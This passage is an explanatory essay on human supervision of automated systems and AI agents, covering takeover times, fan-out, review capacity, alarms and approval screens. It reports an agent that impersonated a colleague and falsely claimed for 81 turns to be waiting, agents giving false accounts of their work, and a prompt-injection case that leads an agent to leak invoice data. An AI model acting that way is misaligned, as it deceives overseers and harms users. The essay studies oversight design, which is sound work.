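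An attentive Uber operator could have reacted in time, but the arrangement left little margin even for someone who followed the rules. In the Level 2 conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average takeover time was 2.14 seconds. The operator should have been quicker than that, because she was instructed to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Attention would have made a large difference even if she had braked a quarter of a second too late, because the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly half the actual speed.

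The software tracked an object for more than five seconds before it alerted the operator, 0.2 seconds before impact. That left too little time to take over, since even the fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies was 0.69 seconds.

Uber had suppressed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The fear was reasonable, since a system that warns or brakes earlier has weaker evidence and will be wrong more often. But Uber relied on the operator to handle the emergency and didn't alert her to it. If, after the one-second suppression, the hardest braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, it didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact.

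The car also had a factory-fitted Volvo system that could warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. In a simulation, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a closed track, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on, phased out the suppression and let its own software brake to reduce the force of a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car.

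The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The Straits Times column cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame when a complex system fails. The operator was at fault for watching television, but she was also the main safeguard in a system designed so that she had to step in when almost no time was left.

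### Alternatives to a takeover

In the Volvo system, the person drives and the machine steps in if she reacts too late, which reverses the usual roles. When the machine does the main work, there are four other ways to avoid relying on a person to take over quickly.

The first is a safe stop, in which the machine brings itself to a low-risk state without waiting for anyone. Uber's car could do a mild version of this. Before it reached the edge of its mapped area, it alerted the operator, and if she didn't respond, it sounded another alert and gradually slowed down. The payment agent could stop if its daily total reached twice the usual amount. A safe stop doesn't depend on how fast a person reacts, but it works only for trouble the machine can recognise. The Tempe software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

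If nothing gets worse while an action waits, delaying it is simpler. The machine doesn't have to recognize its own errors, and the supervisor gets time to find evidence. Limiting the machine's speed also gives the supervisor time. Suppose a software update at nine in the morning makes an AI agent pay every invoice in the wrong currency, and a clerk notices at three. If the agent pays the day's 500 invoices at once, it will have got all of them wrong. With a cap of 25 payments an hour, day and night, it can still pay 500 a day, but it will have made only 150 wrong payments by three o'clock. If each payment is held for a full day, the bank will have sent none of the wrong ones. A car approaching a lorry can't delay its response in this way, because waiting would cause the collision.

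When an action can be reversed, a supervisor can undo the harm afterward instead of having to prevent it. A coding agent can work on a copy of a program, which the developer can throw away if they dislike the result. Sending an email or releasing a customer file can't be undone, so these actions need a hold or an approval beforehand, as payments to new accounts do.

Reversing an agent's actions also depends on someone noticing them. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the access in August, and the government received notice in September. A button that stops an agent within a second is of little use if nobody notices the failure for at least a month. Notifying the owner of an affected system needs its own deadline, because the owner can often do what the agent's supervisor can't, such as closing an account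 or searching the access records.

The last alternative is for a person to advise the system remotely without controlling it. For example, the person might tell a driverless car which lane is open while the car does its own steering and braking. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses this arrangement. Provided the car can wait safely, a slow connection or a slow answer matters less than it would if the person were steering remotely. Similarly, the payment agent could ask the clerk which of two contracts applies and process other invoices while it waits.

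Remote advice works badly when many machines need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The company said the surge in requests caused delays and added to the congestion. Any plan for one person to advise several machines has to allow for a single cause affecting them all at once.

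### When stopping is dangerous

All four alternatives assume that there is a safe state to wait in, but a busy road may not have one. In 25 of the 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's count doesn't show how many of these followed sudden braking, but the risk of such collisions is why engineers worry about a car that stops for no visible reason.

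A stop can also go wrong when the machine misjudges what has happened. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is often the right thing to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. Staying where it was would have been safer. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop where it is, and a patient on a ventilator needs another source of breathing support before anyone turns it off.

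Stopping software can also leave it in a dangerous state. If someone stops the payment agent after the bank has sent the money but before the agent has recorded the payment, the agent restarts, finds the invoice still marked as unpaid, and pays it again. A company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank refuses a second request with the same number. Stopping all payments for three days could also leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff.

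The clerk therefore needs more than one way to stop the agent. If she suspects an error, the agent can finish the payment in progress and start no new ones. If she suspects fraud, she should be able to freeze every payment the bank hasn't sent yet. If the agent no longer follows instructions, someone has to withdraw its access at the bank. The company should test each kind of stop with small payments, at different points in the process, and check afterwards which payments went out and whether the records agree.

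## How many systems one person can supervise

A clerk who can stop one payment agent in time may be too late if she supervises three and they all need her at once. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without keeping any of them waiting. Roboticists have a simple formula for fan-out, but the result is an upper limit rather than a safe staffing level.

### Deriving fan-out

The formula needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

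IT / (NT + IT)

If each robot takes a fifth of her time, she can manage five. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of this share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If each robot runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 robots. While the first robot runs, the supervisor can spend 3 minutes on each of the other four and return to the first just as it needs attention again.

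The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent, so that one robot's trouble doesn't affect another's work. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) extends it to teams of different robots by checking whether each robot can run unattended for as long as the supervisor needs to attend to the others. A robot that can run alone for only 5 minutes fails this test if two others need 3 minutes of attention each.

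Neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. An employer who tolerates worse work can leave the machine alone for longer and report a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that even slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

### When several machines need help at once

Real machines don't take turns so neatly. Suppose that the two times vary randomly around averages of 12 and 3 minutes. A standard queueing calculation then gives these results:

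| Robots | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average wait for attention | Robots running unattended, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 minutes | 3.9 |

Five robots is supposedly the most one person can supervise. With that many, a robot that needs help waits almost four minutes on average, even though the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time. Adding three more robots increases the number running by less than one.

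Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct the formula by adding waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding three minutes of waiting per cycle reduces the number of robots in the example to 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3. The correction treats a robot's wait as time that takes up the supervisor's attention. This is too strict when the robot is in a queue, since she is busy helping another one, but it makes more sense when she is free and hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction.

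The researchers measured the waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers. Each person supervised four simulated drones on two 30-minute attack missions, with one of four kinds of software support. Including waiting in the formula lowered estimated capacity on the busier mission by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the participant was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the participant hadn't noticed that they needed help.

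More automation didn't remove the problem. The 36% fall occurred with software that armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Participants struggled most with software that recommended changes to the schedule, because they kept trying to perfect it and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each of the four versions, so the ranking is uncertain. But the large gap between the two kinds of waiting suggests that a company should first help its supervisors notice trouble, and then help them respond faster.

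### Switching costs and machines that fail without asking

A supervisor who returns to a machine has to work out what it has been doing, and Crandall and colleagues note that its performance may keep falling in the meantime. If catching up adds a minute to the 3 minutes of help, fan-out in the example drops from 5 to 4. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this catch-up time separately, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood the situation. It probably grows with the number of machines, since the supervisor has more to remember. An interaction time measured with one robot will therefore tend to be too short for a team of five.

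The formula also assumes that the supervisor returns at the right moment. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run from how long its supervisor thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and that the error grows as the supervisor's estimate becomes less accurate. If she trusts the 12-minute robot for only 6 minutes, she can manage 6/3 + 1 = 3 such robots. If she trusts it for 20 minutes, it may stand idle or do damage for 8 minutes in every cycle.

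A supervisor can easily see that a robot has failed when it stops at an obstacle, but AI agents often carry on after failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor watching many agents would have seen nothing unusual about one that was waiting.

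Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but a problem was flagged in only 31%. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their own errors in time. The results do show that supervisors who wait for requests will miss many failures. Supervisors therefore also have to check agents that haven't asked for help, and the time this takes should count as interaction time.

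### One commander and a hundred robots

The highest numbers come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on a field exercise in November 2021. In the exercise, a commander wearing a virtual reality headset sent drones and ground robots through a mock town to find targets and disable simulated threats. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

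An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that the commanders crossed the overload threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time.

This is far more than the four robots one person supervised in DARPA's underground competition, mainly because the commander didn't supervise the vehicles one by one. The team planned each mission beforehand. During the mission, the commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries were low. The commander focused on groups and tactics, so the ratio of vehicles to people is a poor measure of how many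 independent machines one person can manage. The mission could also succeed after many vehicles had dropped out, whereas a company can't accept losing a share of its suppliers.

The study had only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. Other people watched for safety hazards in the field and changed the batteries, while the experimenter relayed messages. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model in place of measured visual workload. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. For the largest swarm, with 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, the two commanders shared the work and the researchers recorded no workload data. The exercise shows that an expert with a support crew can direct about a hundred vehicles, but not that a newly trained operator could do it alone.

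### Remote assistance for driverless cars

In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its fleet of about 3,000 driverless taxis. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once, so each agent covers fewer than that.

In 2023, Cruise, which has since stopped running robotaxis, released figures that can be compared with the formula. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, which implies a fan-out of 25 to 50. The company said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which is fewer cars per assistant than the formula allows. At those ratios, an assistant would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

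It had good reason to, because many cars in one city can need help at once. Suppose 600 of Waymo's cars ask for help at the same moment, as many did in the San Francisco power cut, and each answer takes a minute. Even if all 70 agents could take requests from that city, they would need almost nine minutes to answer every car. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many people a company needs. The company also has to work out how long the last machine would wait in the worst plausible surge, and whether it could wait safely.

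These ratios also depend on the cars detecting when they need help. Remote assistants mostly answer questions and don't watch the road for all 43 cars, so the ratios don't show how many cars one person could monitor for unreported mistakes.

### Too much work and too little

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing example, one person could supervise at most four robots without exceeding that limit. The threshold comes mostly from simulated vehicle control, so it is only a rough guide for office work. Still, people need some spare time in any job where requests arrive unpredictably.

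Staffing for a surge leaves people with little to do on ordinary days, and they can become distracted. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, during which the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. Yet the second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session and scored only 1% below the best, because he switched back to the task at regular intervals.

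An employer can therefore give supervisors other work that they can drop at once, and have the system alert them when something needs attention. The employer doesn't have to fill every quiet minute or forbid all distraction. Supervisors still need to check regularly for failures that trigger no alert.

### When AI agents produce more than people can review

People who supervise AI agents often spend most of their interaction time reviewing finished work. Suppose a coding agent works alone for 60 minutes on a change that takes 30 minutes to review. One developer can supervise 60/30 + 1 = 3 such agents. If a new model does the same work in 30 minutes, fan-out falls to 2. The developer can review two changes an hour in either case, so a faster agent only fills the review queue sooner. For this kind of work, the number of properly reviewed outputs per hour measures capacity better than the number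 of agents.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output per engineer with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. By April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

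| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. About nine times as many pull requests went without any human review as before, based on the shares and the growth in volume. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

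This doesn't prove that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss defects that take longer to surface and code that has become harder to maintain. Reviewers may also have read a change carefully and approved it without comment. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and deliberately let some changes through without human approval. It does clearly show that commented reviews per person didn't rise with the volume of work.

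Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked code review in AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. For "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis detected any AI-written pull requests, so AI agents can't fully explain why their rate is low.

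### Choosing what to review

The payment company can't avoid this choice either. Even if the clerk needs only two minutes per payment, instead of the three assumed so far, checking all 10,000 takes 333 hours a month. A random 10% sample takes 33 hours and reaches about 10 of the 100 wrong payments. Checking the payments held by the 2% rule does better, because 30 of those 300 are wrong:

| What the clerk checks | Payments | Hours | Wrong payments among them |
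|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 333 | 100 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 33 | about 10 |
| Payments held by the 2% rule | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Held payments and 700 random others | 1,000 | 33 | about 35 |

An hour spent checking held payments covers ten times as many errors as an hour spent checking a random sample. When choosing which payments to check, reviewers can also consider how much money an error would cost. A €40,000 payment with a 0.5% chance of being wrong puts €200 at risk on average, while a €200 payment with a 10% chance puts €20 at risk, so the larger payment should come first if both take equally long to check.

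Risk-based selection finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for. A fraudster who learns about the 2% rule can overcharge by 1.9%, and an agent that misapplies a tax rule may do so on payments that look ordinary. Random checks can uncover these errors and show roughly how many risk-based selection misses. If the clerk finds 5 wrong payments among the 700 random ones, the best estimate is that about 70 of the 9,700 payments not selected for risk are wrong, though the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 160. Six months of similar results would narrow the range to about 50 to 100.

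Random sampling often misses rare disasters. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of the month's five forged bank notices, so the clerk still has to phone every supplier whose account has changed.

### How much to send to a reviewer

In many agent systems, software selects risky actions and pauses them until a person approves them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested how consistently three raters judged 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files. The raters labelled each action as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The most permissive rater called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious only 45.

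The raters, however, were a language model playing three characters, including a cautious one and a pragmatic one, so the instructions themselves created some disagreement. Turan had also chosen many difficult cases. How often human reviewers would disagree is unknown, but a company can easily check its own clerks by having two of them label the same 100 payments before it turns either clerk's judgement into a rule.

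Turan then simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests and becomes less reliable with each one after that. With a limit of 50 requests, sending the reviewer every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 22% when only the riskiest 72% of actions were sent. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones that also need approval.

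The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do. It shows that if they do, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. The percentages also depend on how poorly the software distinguished dangerous actions from safe ones in this set.

A company can apply the idea by adding up the hours before it adds a new check. The clerk's phone calls take 10 hours a month, and the held payments and random sample take 33. If maintaining the rules and answering suppliers takes another 15, supervising one payment agent takes her 58 hours a month. If the company plans to fill no more than 70% of her 160 hours, she has 112 available, which is enough for one agent but not quite for two. If a bank merger changes the account numbers of 600 suppliers in one month, the calls alone will take 100 hours. The company should then hold those payments for longer or bring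 in a second person, because a clerk making ten times as many calls in the same time will start skipping the questions that expose a forgery.

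## What to show the supervisor and when to ask for approval

A company short of review time can send its clerk fewer approval requests or make each request easier to judge. Either way, it has to decide which events interrupt her, what evidence she sees, how she learns that the agent is unsure, and how much effort an approval takes.

### Which events should interrupt the supervisor

When faults are rare, an alarm with a low threshold mostly flags correct cases, as a suspicious reviewer would. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 payments are wrong, and the payment company's software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are true.

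People learn how often alarms are true and respond accordingly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true.

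If the clerk does the same, she checks 15% of the alarms and catches about 14 of the 100 wrong payments. Suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the software flags only 60% of wrong payments and 0.5% of right ones. The software then gives about 110 alarms, of which 55% are true. The clerk checks 55% of the alarms and catches 33 wrong payments. She catches more with the less sensitive setting because she checks a larger share of its alarms. She would catch even more with the more sensitive setting if she checked all 585 alarms, but that would take 29 hours at three minutes each.

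False alarms don't always have this effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision warnings from five US air traffic control centres in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no sign that these controllers ignored true warnings or reacted more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their own screens, so they can judge a warning at a glance. False alarms probably do less damage when they are this easy to check.

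A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the blocked actions cut this to 0.4%. But the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, though the test included only 52 such actions. After a block, the agent first tries another approach, and it asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

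A system can also decide when to interrupt the user based on whether an action can be undone. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds an agent's changes for the user to review together at the end. It interrupts the user beforehand only for sensitive accesses, such as reading a secret key, which can't be undone. The agent can also inspect and undo its own changes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less.

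The payment agent could similarly prepare a day's ordinary payments as one batch for the clerk to release, though she would still have to find any bad ones.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Designers often try to help a reviewer by explaining how the machine reached its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help, with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They saw an AI system's recommended answer and its confidence as a percentage. The system was about as accurate as they were. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the test answer.

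On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Reasons for an answer can make it more convincing even if it is wrong.

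In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain by checking. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. They helped less when the explanation itself was hard to check. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

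This suggests testing any explanation by whether it helps the reviewer find an error faster than she could without it. "Approved because the invoice matches the order" fails this test, since the clerk still has to open both documents. A screen that shows €4,200 on the order beside €4,620 on the invoice passes. The same reasoning may explain why physicians in the experiment described earlier accepted more wrong advice when it came with a citation, since a citation makes advice easier to check only if the reader opens it.

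### Finding errors in an agent's trace

An AI agent usually explains its work to its supervisor through a trace, a record of its steps and reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the trace of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

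In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and used the existing trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

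The second study compared three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without showing that it copied the wrong price.

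For the final study, the researchers built a new display based on the specification. A symbol showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and a link led to the relevant step in the full trace. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the old trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
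| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display came out slightly ahead because participants rejected two correct answers with the old trace and none with the new display. The new display made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

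With 12 participants, all of these estimates are imprecise. Of the three differences in the table, only the rise in confidence has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the display from the agent's own account, so a requirement received a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. In the first study, one participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to an online food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

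Public reports of coding agents misusing files give more reason to distrust an agent's account of its work. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 of them. In the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. People mostly report failures, so these shares don't apply to ordinary work. Even so, a tick beside "bank account confirmed" should depend on a record of the phone call, not on the payment agent's statement that someone made it.

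### Approving an action whose danger lies in earlier steps

The reason to refuse an approval request may lie several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. One supplier's note contains instructions aimed at the agent (a prompt injection), and the agent copies full invoice rows into a file. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

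The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
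| The details, the user's restrictions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction, then described what the action would do given the earlier steps, for example that the attachment contained material from full invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each statement linked to the records behind it. The screen did not show whether the action would break the restriction, so the volunteers still had to compare the consequence with the restriction themselves.

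Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The advantage of the summary over the log, which contained the same facts, is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, volunteers approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the summary, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. They also decided about five seconds faster with the summary. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and the same number with the log.

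With the summary, the volunteers were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones than with the short description, and they were also more likely to refuse both kinds. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. These figures are approximate because they pool all the volunteers.

That second change matters when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose the payment agent asks for approval 10,000 times a month and 1% of its requests are unsafe. At the study's rates, the results would be as follows:

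| | Unsafe actions stopped, out of 100 | Legitimate actions refused, out of 9,900 | Hours at the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45 | about 825 | 45 |
| Summary of consequences | 76 | about 1,400 | 92 |

With the summary, only about one refusal in 19 would stop an unsafe action. By the break-even condition, those refusals are worthwhile only if an unsafe action does at least 18 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A real clerk would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe, because people flag less often when they rarely see violations.

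The company can do much better by having software choose which requests the clerk sees. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that records where each file's contents came from and compares every action with the user's restrictions. Counting the actions it marked as uncertain, the program flagged 94% of unsafe actions and 6% of legitimate ones. If the clerk saw only flagged requests and made mistakes at the same rates as the volunteers, she would review about 670 requests a month in roughly six hours. She would stop 71 unsafe actions and refuse about 80 legitimate ones.

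This calculation assumes that the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to the program's and that the program has a complete record of what the agent did. The program detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when the record was complete, but only 64% when part of it was missing.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence percentage is useful only if it matches how often the machine is right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the review classifiers' percentages initially didn't match their accuracy, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to anyone. A company can check for the same problem using past work. About nine in ten of the payments to which the agent assigned 90% confidence should have been right. If only seven in ten were, the percentage will mislead the clerk.

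Even an accurate confidence percentage may not change what people do. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) added one to an AI system's explanations whenever the system was unsure, and found no significant effect on people's decisions.

A reviewer also can't tell from a percentage what to do next. The new display for Magentic-UI distinguished between requirements that the agent had met, those that the evidence contradicted, and those for which it had found too little information. Participants in the earlier comparison had asked for this distinction and had praised the list of assumptions. With the payment agent, the clerk should phone the supplier if she sees "the account number has changed" and ask the warehouse if she sees "no delivery record found", but "70% confident" could mean either. The agent should also list assumptions that affect the amount, such as which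 day's exchange rate it used.

### Making the reviewer commit first

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer at once may never form an opinion of her own. In a commit-first design, she gives her judgement before she sees the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others that also force people to think.

Their analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the results were:

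| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | No suggestion |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three designs that force thinking | 27% | 48% |

The three designs reduced overreliance but didn't remove it, and people without the AI still did much better on these pictures. The study found no significant differences among the designs, so it doesn't show that committing first is better than waiting. Reliance on wrong advice didn't fall significantly for the whole decision, which includes the choice of substitute.

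Across all the pictures, people who had to think first picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Since the first group did better when the AI was wrong, it must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so busy staff will probably look for ways around them.

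Commit-first designs are therefore best kept for cases where following a wrong suggestion would do serious harm. For the 60 payments a month to changed accounts, the clerk can record what the supplier said on the phone before the screen shows the agent's recommendation. This adds almost no work because she has to make the call anyway, whereas checking 10,000 ordinary payments this way would mean redoing the agent's job.

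### How people treat approval prompts in real use

Most agents let users approve an action with a single click, and users nearly always do. Anthropic's article on building auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

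A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which is more informative than the approval rate. People may reject plans more often because they can read a plan and it affects the whole task, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

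Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts by paying 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because there are so many. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

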